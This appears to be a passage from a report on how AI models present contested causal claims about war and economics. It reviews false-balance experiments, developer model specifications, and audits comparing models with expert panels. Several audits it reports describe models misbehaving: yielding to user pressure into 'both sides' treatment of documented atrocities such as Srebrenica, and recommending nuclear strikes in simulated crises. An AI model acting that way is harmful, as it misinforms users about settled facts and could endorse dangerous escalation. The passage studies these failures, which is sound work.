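Weighting by evidence is the best default for a causal claim. But someone has to judge the evidence, and a developer who admires Oneal and Russett may judge it differently from one who admires Barbieri. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the record behind each judgement and asking a critic from each side to check it. The share of experts who hold each view is a useful second opinion. If a developer gives a claim 90% and a panel of specialists gives it 50%, the developer should find out why before the model repeats either number.

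### What false balance does to readers

Journalists have faced the same choice for decades, and psychologists have measured the effect of quoting one expert on each side. The most relevant experiment is in Koehler (2016), *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, which used real opinions from a panel of economists at leading American universities. Each of the 393 participants read one of four statements and saw how the panel had divided on it (Table 14).

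| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

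Some participants saw only these percentages. Others also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Everyone then judged how much the panel agreed. For example, they estimated the probability that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion. The correct answer is close to nine in ten for the carbon tax and about one in three for the minimum wage.

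The two comments made the economists seem considerably more divided on the first two statements, even though the same screen showed the exact percentages. The comments made little difference on the last two, where the panel really was divided. Participants who read the comments were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough about the first two statements to guide government policy.

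Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. Participants who read each film's best and worst reviews alongside the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was modest, lowering the average score they gave the acclaimed films by about two to five points out of 100. It was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first, so people who read the excerpts closely may be more affected.

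This suggests that adding "most experts agree" to an answer with two opposing quotations won't fully correct the impression that experts are evenly divided. When only a small minority disagrees, a model should instead mention its view in a clause, with the size of the minority and its main reason for disagreeing. Quoting both sides seems to do little harm when specialists are evenly split.

Participants were more willing to let the panel's opinion guide policy when the comment from the economist who agreed came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87). The order of the comments didn't significantly change how much agreement participants perceived, so this result deserves less weight than the main one.

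A short quotation can also exaggerate a disagreement. The economist who disagreed about taxi prices objected that efficiency and welfare are different things, but added, "This is probably a good policy". Similarly, a model that quotes Barbieri against Oneal and Russett without mentioning that the two sides measured trade differently would make their disagreement look simpler than it is.

The participants were paid Americans recruited online, and few probably had strong feelings about taxi fares. But there is similar evidence on a more heated subject. Northwestern University (2022) reports that presenting climate change as a debate between two sides can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. The university also reports that a statement emphasising the consensus helped by reducing the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change.

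Developers can probably worry less that reporting the share of experts who hold each view will overwhelm users' own judgement. Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans how economists' opinions divided on five policy issues and found only small to moderate changes in what the public thought.

### Announcing a consensus that does not exist

The opposite mistake is to report agreement that nobody has measured, or to treat agreement on one claim as agreement on another. For example, "Political scientists agree on the democratic peace" is roughly true if it means they agree that democracies rarely fight each other, but they don't agree on why.

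Leaving out undecided experts can also make a minority look like a majority. In Table 14, 40% of the economists blamed automation for stagnant wages, but they made up 63% of those who took a side (40 out of 64). Saying that "most economists with a view blame automation" would therefore be accurate but misleading.

Users have trouble detecting a false claim of consensus because it gives them no reason to look further. A model's answer in 2005 that researchers agreed inequality doesn't cause civil war would have given them no sign that inequality between groups was still largely untested. "The best-known studies found no clear effect" would have been true and left open the possibility that later studies would find one.

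### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revised rules let a model take a side when a user asks, but that it should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty.

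OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, has several rules that bear on disputed claims. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It should present a case for almost any position on request. The facts in an answer shouldn't change with the user's phrasing. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission. An answer about trade that knowingly left out reverse causation would arguably break that last rule.

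Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples have a similar gap. They include whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which has an obvious answer, and affirmative action, where people disagree about what is fair, but neither resembles a causal claim that is 65% likely to be true.

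Anthropic uses an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train its Claude models. It asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and to avoid volunteering political opinions, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. But it also asks Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. It calls giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

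Both companies have also tested their models for political bias. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. According to TokenFeed, two Claude models scored 95% and 96% in 2026 on Anthropic's evaluations of how evenly Claude responds to requests from across the political spectrum. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. The faults it measured included covering one side of an issue more fully than the other.

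These tests can detect a model that writes a passionate essay for one party and a grudging one for the other, but they don't measure whether an answer about war is accurate. A model could score well on evenness by writing equally good essays for "trade prevents war" and "trade causes war", or by falsely describing the two claims as equally supported.

### Do rules for values suit questions of fact?

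Rules about even-handedness make most sense for disputes about values. If two citizens disagree about whether national independence matters more than prosperity, a company has no obvious right to settle it for them, and treating their views equally respects them both. But if they disagree about the effect of trade and the evidence favours one estimate, presenting both estimates as equally sound misinforms them.

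Many questions about war mix facts and values. Suppose a trade agreement would lower the yearly risk of a clash with a neighbour from 4% to 3.7% and put 10,000 people out of work. Whether those numbers are right is a question of fact, but whether the agreement is worth it also depends on what the user values. To separate the two, the model can ask what people would still disagree about if they accepted the same facts. It should be even-handed about that part and follow the evidence on the rest.

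The difference is easy to miss because causal claims become associated with political positions. Governments have used the democratic peace to justify promoting democracy abroad, and people on the left may be more inclined to blame war on inequality. A model trained to be cautious about politics might therefore treat "democracies rarely fight each other" as an opinion.

Anthropic's rules can handle these cases if developers apply them together. Claude can present several perspectives under the first rule and give each the confidence it deserves under the second. Applying only the first would produce false balance. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user insists that the model pick a side in an unspecified debate, and the recommended reply is to flip an imaginary coin. That is harmless when the model knows nothing about the debate, but it would work badly for a causal claim. On trade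 and conflict, it would ignore the evidence that supports an estimate of 65% rather than 50%.

### Showing the range of reasonable views

Some researchers want models not only to answer fairly but also to show users the whole range of reasonable answers. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. In 2025, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,209 Americans. They measured the share of people's distinct viewpoints that an answer represents, so a perfect score is 1. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41.

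By this measure, current answers leave out many people's views, which is a failing on questions of value. For a causal claim, though, the viewpoints should come from researchers who know the evidence rather than from the general public. A score that only counts viewpoints also ignores how plausible each one is. Suppose specialists think there is a 65% chance that trade lowers the risk of conflict, a 25% chance that it makes little difference and a 10% chance that it raises the risk. An answer covering the first two positions would get the same score as one covering the first and third, even though the first two account for 90% of the probability and the other pair for 75%. A developer could score answers by that percentage and separately check whether the wording gives each position the right weight.

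### A worked answer: "Does trade prevent war?"

Here is a poor draft of the kind a chatbot might produce:

> Liberals believe that trade prevents war, while realists argue that it causes war. Studies have found that trade reduces conflict by making war more expensive, but World War I shows that trade does not always keep the peace. Most experts agree that trade may promote peace and that other factors also matter.

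It sounds balanced, but almost every phrase has a fault (Table 15).

| Phrase | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "complex and highly debated" | Applies to nearly any question about war | Open with the conclusion and its probability |
| "Liberals believe…, while realists argue…" | Treats schools as findings, simplifies both and leaves out "little difference" | Describe positions on the claim itself |
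| "Studies have shown that trade reduces conflict" | Turns a disputed association into an established cause | Give the pattern and the cause separate sentences |
| "by making war more expensive" | Presents one possible mechanism as part of the result | Call it an explanation that researchers have proposed |
| "World War I proves" | One war can't show whether trade lowers the risk | Explain what the example can show, or leave it out |
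| "Most experts agree" | No representative survey has asked them | Name the researchers who hold each view |
| "may promote peace" | Could refer to the probability, the size of the effect or the quality of the evidence | State each one that matters |

The draft also never specifies which trade it means, or that most of the evidence concerns clashes smaller than war.

A good answer in one sentence could be:

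> Trade between neighbouring countries probably (about 65%) makes military conflict between them slightly less likely, but researchers disagree, partly because conflict also reduces trade.

This gives the direction, probability and size of the effect, and the main reason for doubt. It has no room to explain that "conflict" includes much more than war, which is the first thing to add in a paragraph:

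> More trade between neighbours probably (about 65%) lowers their risk of military conflict, but only a little. Countries that trade more with each other tend to have fewer military conflicts. Most of the evidence is about threats and small clashes, because full-scale wars are too rare to study well. The main reason for doubt is that conflict also reduces trade, which can make trade seem to prevent more conflict than it does. Some researchers find no reliable effect after allowing for this, and others find one mainly between democracies. Trade with the rest of the world could raise the risk, because a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them.

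A full page has room for names, numbers and the famous counterexample:

> If two neighbouring countries trade more with each other, their risk of a military conflict probably (about 65%) falls, but only a little. The evidence is weaker for full-scale war than for smaller clashes. Researchers have proposed several reasons why trade might help, including that war would destroy business both sides value and that exporters may press their government to avoid it, but nobody has established which matters most. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied conflicts between 1950 and 2000, counting displays of force as well as fighting. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated that the average chance of a conflict in 2000 was 4.46%, and that it would have been 4.81% if these countries' trade with each other had stayed at its 1970 level. The biggest problem in measuring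 the effect is that conflict reduces trade, so peaceful neighbours would trade more than hostile ones even if trade did nothing for peace. Two teams tried to separate the two effects. Omar Keshk, Rafael Reuveny and Brian Pollins found only weak and inconsistent evidence that trade reduces conflict, while Håvard Hegre, John Oneal and Bruce Russett concluded that it does, partly because the teams accounted differently for distance and the size of countries. Martin and his colleagues also found that trade with the rest of the world made conflict between neighbours more likely, perhaps because each had less to lose by fighting the other, but a later study using different years and a narrower definition of conflict did not find this. People often point out that Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, which shows that trade doesn't always prevent war, but a single case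 can't show whether trade makes war less likely. No survey shows what most specialists think, so the 65% is a judgement based on the published studies, and another careful reader might say 55% or 75%.

The page-long answer adds detail, but its first sentence and probability match those of the one-paragraph answer. A user who stops reading early should get the same conclusion in less detail.

### When the user asks for the model's own judgement

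A user may reply, "I don't want a survey of the field. What do you think?" Another summary of both sides would be evasive, and both companies' rules leave room for a direct answer:

> I'm about 65% confident that trade between neighbours makes conflict between them less likely. Several studies find an association between trade and peace even after accounting for distance and the power of the countries. I'm not more confident because, in one of the best studies, the association was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. Whether your government should sign a particular trade deal also depends on what the deal costs and what you care about.

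The probability should stay the same when the user asks for the model's opinion. If it rose to 90%, either the first figure was too low or the second is too high. A hint about which answer the user prefers shouldn't change it either. If the user insists on a single word, the model should reply "yes", since that is more likely to be right than "no".

The model's estimate comes from the same studies as the longer answer and adds no new evidence, so the user also shouldn't count the model as another expert. In 2025, OpenAI asked its models to remind users who press them to take a side that the reply doesn't necessarily reflect the company's view. For a question of fact, giving the reasons for the estimate, as this answer does, is more useful because the user can check them.

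## How closely models have tracked expert opinion

The closest comparisons between language models and experts use the standing panel of economists run by the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago. Koehler drew on the same panel for his experiment on false balance.

### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with this panel in March 2026. The comparison covered 885 propositions from November 2011 to January 2026, to which 179 economists had given 45,983 responses. Every model received the same prompt, which told it to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain its choice in one or two sentences and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

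The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 63.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 58.9% of the time. The economists themselves gave that answer only 52.4% of the time, even though each economist's own vote helped decide which answer was most common. Thirteen of the 15 models chose it more often than the economists did, but that doesn't mean those models were right more often, because the most common answer can be wrong.

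Gürdal and Torul also counted near matches, where a model's answer was within one step of the most common answer. The rates ranged from 78.0% to 96.6%, but near matches are easy to get, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would get one whenever the most common answer was "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree".

Table 16 compares how often economists and models chose each option. It leaves out the 17.9% of cases in which economists gave no opinion, since the models could not abstain.

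| Answer | Economists | Average of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The models agreed with propositions about as often as the economists did, but they almost never agreed strongly. Their overall rate of "strongly agree" was 0.1%, compared with 13.1% for the economists when abstentions are included. Nearly all of the models' strong agreement came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose "strongly agree" for 1.4% of propositions. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the training that teaches models to sound neutral. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models chose "strongly disagree" almost as often as the economists did.

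This tendency also lowers the models' scores. When "strongly agree" was the most common answer, a model that answered "agree" did not match exactly, even though it had the direction right. If models treat research on war in the same way, they will tend to understate its best-supported findings, such as the rarity of wars between democracies.

The averages don't show the large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" about a third of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so less than 1% of the time.

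All these results come from one prompt, so nobody knows how much they would change with different wording. Gürdal and Torul also left optional reasoning modes off, so most of the models answered without reasoning first. The two DeepSeek models that always reason before answering scored 56.1% and 51.6%, and a third DeepSeek model that doesn't scored 54.8%. Three models from one company are too few to show whether reasoning helps.

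### When the experts disagree

Models matched economists' opinions less often on questions asked after 2019. Gürdal and Torul found that the time trend in the models' errors shrank by about three-quarters, and was no longer statistically significant, once they accounted for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain. They conclude that the models erred because the questions were contested, not because they were recent.

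Part of this result follows from the error measure, which is the distance between a model's answer and the economists' most common answer. Suppose 90% of economists agree with one proposition and 10% are uncertain. On a second proposition, 40% agree, 30% are uncertain and 30% disagree. If the economists were scored the same way, their average error would rise from 0.1 steps on the first proposition to 0.9 steps on the second (0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2), although their expertise had not changed.

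To show that models do worse than experts on contested questions, researchers would have to compare a model's error with a single economist's error on the same question. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the most common answer is a weak standard when economists are split, but their main conclusion still depends on that standard.

The effect is also modest. When the share of uncertain economists was ten percentage points higher, the models' average error was about 0.08 steps larger. Disagreement, uncertainty and the year together explained less than 9% of the variation in error.

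Gürdal and Torul then tested whether models were reproducing published opinions from their training data, by checking whether errors jumped on propositions that appeared after that data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 steps at the cutoff (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's did not clearly change. Both models are old, and two cases can't show which pattern is typical. A model meant to convey the literature can reasonably reproduce it, but one that relies on its training data will miss later findings.

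### How sure the models were

The models reported an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Table 17 gives the calibration error for the economists and six of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence, treated as a probability, and accuracy, which here means giving the economists' most common answer.

| Respondent | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
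|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.218 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.061 | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.101 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 0.206 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.7% | 51.6% | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 0.232 | 0.300 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.391 | 0.396 |

In *Silicon Experts*, 13 of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists, although the abstract emphasises severe miscalibration in several leading models, a description that fits Grok 4.1. Yet 14 of the 15 models were more overconfident on average than the economists, whose errors partly cancelled out. The economists' average confidence was close to their average accuracy, but the most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones did.

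That pattern doesn't show that confident economists are bad judges. A confidence rating of 9 means an economist is sure of the answer, not that they expect most colleagues to agree. An economist with good evidence for a minority view would be scored as badly calibrated, so the comparison gives no reason to trust a model's confidence over a specialist's.

Only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had better Brier scores than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. Even GPT-5.2 would have improved its score, from 0.238 to 0.231, by stating 63.6% confidence, its average accuracy, for every proposition. All 15 models would have scored better by always stating their own average accuracy, so none of them gained anything overall by varying their confidence between propositions.

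Some models' confidence still helped predict their accuracy. When Grok 4's stated confidence was ten percentage points higher, it was about 12 points more likely to match the majority. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 7 points. Both were overconfident overall, but a developer could correct that by scaling their confidence down. For Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidence had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy, so scaling wouldn't help.

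Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less confident about propositions that divided the economists, while Grok 4.1 was only slightly less confident about them. A model like Grok 4.1 would probably sound almost as sure of the contested claim that democracy causes peace as of the claim that wars between democracies are rare.

### Reading conviction from explanations

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models held stronger views than their votes showed. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a typical justification for each of the five answers to every proposition. They turned these texts and the models' own explanations into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar each explanation was to each justification. If *s*ₖ is the similarity to the justification for answer *k*, the explanation's score for that answer is:

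πₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/0.01) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/0.01)

By this measure, "strongly agree" had an average weight of 22.3% in the models' explanations, although the models chose it only 0.1% of the time. Gürdal and Torul take this gap as evidence that training suppresses convictions that the explanations reveal.

The method is too fragile to support that conclusion. Dividing similarity scores by 0.01 magnifies small differences, so a justification that scores 0.03 higher than another gets about 20 times the weight (e³ ≈ 20). The justifications for "agree" and "strongly agree" would often be nearly the same, so small differences in phrasing could decide between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference texts and was also one of the models tested, a problem Gürdal and Torul acknowledge. They also compared the models' explanations with the economists' votes, not their written comments, so nobody can tell whether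 the method would make human explanations look more extreme too.

### Whether models adjust when the context changes

Agreeing with a panel is different from knowing what studies found. A cause's effects can also vary by place. Ito, for example, found that trade reduces disputes mainly between democracies. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) built *EconCausal* to test whether models adjust to such differences in economics and finance. They first released the benchmark in October 2025 and were still revising it in October 2026.

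The benchmark draws its causal claims from working papers that leading journals later published. A language model read each paper three times and listed its causal claims, and only those that appeared in at least two readings were kept. Each claim has a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects. Three other models then scored the claims for quality, and this filter removed 27.3% of them, leaving 10,490 claims from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors, two of whom helped create the benchmark, checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the sampled claims that had passed this filter.

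In the main test, a model reads one finding and then answers a question about a similar cause and outcome elsewhere. In one example, the model reads how subsidies affected whether rice farmers in Jiangxi, China, bought weather insurance, then has to say how subsidies affected enrolment in a health insurance programme in Massachusetts.

In the latest version, 19 models averaged 74.8% on 415 such questions. When the correct answer differed from the example, they averaged about 44%. The 12 proprietary models fell from 77.9% to 50.7%, and the seven open models from 69.4% to 33.2%.

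Lee and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on the example given with each question. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models also rarely recognised null results. Their average accuracy on claims with no significant effect was 9.5% in an earlier version of the paper and about 19% in the latest. Null results are uncommon in the data, so a question whose answer is "no effect" will usually come with an example that shows an effect. The questions whose answer differs from the example's therefore include more null results, which models tend to get wrong anyway.

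This weakness matters for questions about war, where "it makes little difference" is often a serious position. The benchmark can't show whether such a position is true, because it records each paper's preferred estimate as the correct answer and labels an insignificant result as no effect. Collier and Hoeffler's inconclusive result on the Gini index would therefore become a finding that inequality has no effect.

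The questions are also hard for people. Three economists each answered ten of them and scored 70.0%, while the proprietary models averaged 68.9% on the same questions. The economists did better when the answer differed from the example (47.2% compared with 36.3%). When the researchers deliberately gave the example the wrong result, the economists scored only 23.3%, compared with 50.3% for the proprietary models. These differences are only suggestive because there were so few questions, but a model's low score doesn't mean an economist would have done better.

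In another test, the researchers removed the setting from each question and gave GPT-4o the option to answer "unknown". It did so for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions. A model that responds this way would probably answer "Does trade prevent war?" without asking which trade or countries the user means.

Scores from this project differ between versions of the paper, so a quoted score needs to include the version. The original abstract, under the title *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships*, reported 40,379 questions, eight models and a best score of 57.6%. A later version reported that proprietary models averaged 37.0% when the example was deliberately wrong, and the latest gives 63.7%. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of models in between, so the rise doesn't measure progress in AI.

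### Which way the models lean

Gürdal and Torul report that models agree more with market-oriented economists. They classed some of the panel as "freshwater" economists, at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, whom they treat as market-oriented, and others as "saltwater" economists, at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, whom they treat as more favourable to government intervention. Compared with economists in neither group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater one. GPT-5.2 showed no difference between the freshwater and saltwater groups.

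Thirteen of the 15 models showed a significant freshwater effect, but that effect compares freshwater economists with those in neither the freshwater nor the saltwater group. Only ten models matched freshwater economists more often than saltwater ones. Of the five models with detailed results, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a gap between the two groups that is clearly larger than its margin of error, by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. An economist's university is also a crude guide to their views.

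The models' explanations showed the opposite pattern. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 propositions where the two imitations clearly disagreed, the explanations from 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. This result depends on the same fragile method as the previous one, and on one model's imitations of two real people.

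A second study also found the opposite tilt. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (April 2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues identified the claims in *EconCausal* on which supporters of markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results. All 20 models they tested were less accurate on these claims than on the rest. The proprietary models averaged 60.8% on these claims and 74.5% on the rest. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result favoured intervention than when it favoured markets, and the average difference across all 20 was 10.5 percentage points.

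The accuracy gap may not come from ideology. In the claims used for this comparison, 57.7% of published results favoured intervention, and the models predicted such results 59.5% of the time. A model that ignored the questions and guessed "intervention" at the same rate as these models would be right on 59.5% of the claims that favoured intervention and 40.5% of those that favoured markets, a gap of 19 points. Some of the observed gap could therefore arise because models have learned which results are more common. The gap also varied widely by topic, at 20.2 points for healthcare but only 1.0 for trade.

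Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards markets in this study too, as did Claude Opus 4.6, so the two studies conflict less about Claude than about models in general.

On broader policy questions, *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) found that four older models' answers matched the expert view on all five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and free trade. On 15 contested topics, the models' default answers leaned liberal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports liberal leanings in replies to real political conversations, though their size varied by model. None of these results shows how a model's answers would lean on the causes of war, where the rival explanations don't divide neatly into left and right.

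### Why one model's answer is not "what AI says"

Two models with the same score can give different answers. If each gets 70 out of 100 questions right, they can disagree on as many as 60 questions if they miss entirely different ones, or on none if they make identical mistakes.

In February 2026, Yang and Wang's *Benchmark Illusion* measured how often models of similar accuracy disagreed with each other on two widely used tests, one with 12,032 multiple-choice questions across 14 disciplines and the other with 448 expert-level science questions. They disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among the best models, the range was 16% to 38%.

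Gürdal and Torul's figures fit this range. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the economic propositions, while two economists gave the same answer to 39.1%. On the most contested third of the propositions, pairs of models agreed 61.0% of the time and pairs of economists 31.2%. Five models are therefore more likely than five economists to share the same mistake. But two models still differed on about three in ten propositions, so a headline such as "AI says trade prevents war" would need to name the model.

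The choice of model can also change research results. Yang and Wang repeated a study of how Russian state television reports economic news, using models in place of the people who had classified the reports. The original study found that the reports were more likely to credit officials for good news than to blame them for bad news. Some models reproduced this result, and others reversed it. A developer who uses a model to sort hundreds of studies of war by their conclusions should therefore check a sample by hand, or at least repeat the work with a different model.

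### Audits of questions about war

No published audit appears to have compared models' answers about the democratic peace, the commercial peace, or the link between inequality and civil war with what specialists believe. The closest is *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), which covers only the war in Ukraine. In September 2026, Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war, ten favouring Russia's position and ten favouring Ukraine's. He put each statement to each model ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores.

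He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so scores can range from −100 to 100, with negative scores favouring Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

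Two of the ten pairs of statements concern the war's causes. One contrasts Russian fears about security with an ambition to dominate Ukraine, and the other contrasts NATO's expansion with Russia's foreign policy. The rest deal mostly with what is justified, legitimate or good for the people involved. The main results combine all ten pairs, so they don't show how much the language changed the models' explanations of the war. The study also has no expert benchmark, so it can't show which language produced the most accurate answers.

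Chupilkin found that answers tended to lean more towards Russia in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but he did not trace any. Poor comprehension could explain some of the pattern, because a model that didn't understand the statements might agree with both sides equally and score near zero. This is plausible for Sango but not for Russian or Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

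The language of a question can also change a model's answers about plain facts. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, comparing its answers in Hebrew with those in Arabic, and its answers in Turkish with those in Kurdish. Its estimates were about 27% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. The University of Zurich points out that most users would struggle to notice this kind of bias. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Chupilkin's results suggest that newer models still have a related problem.

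The way a user frames a request also affects the answer. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (May 2026) tested how models handle documented atrocities such as the Srebrenica genocide. When users pressed for "both sides" or called their request purely academic, failure rates on the five worst-affected configurations reached 87% to 100%. Most configurations otherwise failed 13% to 20% of the time. These failures are false balance on settled facts, and similar pressure could lead the same models to present the rarity of wars between democracies as an open question.

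Other audits test decisions, preferences or forecasts:

- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in simulated nuclear crises. In a crisis between evenly matched sides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.
- *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, Claude Sonnet often abstained and DeepSeek opposed the most.
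- *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios from international relations. Some recommended escalation much more often than others.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to forecast violence. Their forecasts improved when they received recent news and data.

A model could do well on all four and still misreport the research on why wars happen. Someone can forecast fighting in Sudan from last month's news without knowing whether poverty or exclusion started it.

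By December 2026, newer models had replaced most of those tested in the economics audits. Even the October 2026 revision of *EconCausal* reports results for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may well do better, but Gürdal and Torul's results show that this can't be assumed. Grok 4 matched the economists' most common answer 59.0% of the time, while its successor, Grok 4.1, matched it only 45.2% of the time.

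## Testing whether answers follow the literature or popular opinion

The seventh step is to test whether a model's answers follow published research or popular opinion. A model that describes wars between democracies as rare may have learned this from research or from newspaper columns, because both contain the claim, so the test needs claims on which researchers and the public disagree.

It has six stages:

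1. *Write exact propositions*, each with one cause, one outcome and a stated set of countries.
2. *Record two distributions for each proposition.* One is the reference distribution, and the other comes from a public survey that uses the same words.
3. *Keep enough propositions on which the two diverge.*
4. *Ask the model ordinary questions* and collect its answers as free text.
5. *Extract the claims* in each answer.
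6. *Score those claims* against both distributions.

### Where experts and the public disagree

Some of the best-documented disagreements between experts and the public are in economics. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the University of Chicago's panel of economists with representative samples of about 1,000 American households. Across 19 statements, the share who agreed differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. Table 18 lists five of the statements.

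| Statement, in brief | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than standards for cars | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92% | 46% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 51% | 56% |

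The statement about vouchers is useless for this test, because a model that slightly favours vouchers could have learned that from either group. The statement about the carbon tax is much more informative. Gaps between the two groups also tended to be larger on statements that fewer economists were uncertain about, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. If research on war follows the same pattern, its best-established findings will make good test items.

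Comparing only the shares who agree can exaggerate the gap between economists and the public. On one statement about large banks and implicit government support, 65% of the public agreed but only 33% of economists did. Most of the other economists were uncertain or had no opinion. Among those who took a side, 76% of economists and 74% of the public agreed. A developer should therefore record the whole distribution of responses, including uncertainty and no opinion.

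Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* reports a later comparison of economists and the public on ten statements, with an average gap of 25 points. This average isn't comparable with the earlier 35 points because it leaves out people without an opinion. On the statement about a ban on "price gouging", 7% of economists and 80% of the public agreed, but only about 40 members of the public gave an opinion. On the statement about securing supplies of semiconductors, 100% of economists and 95% of the public agreed.

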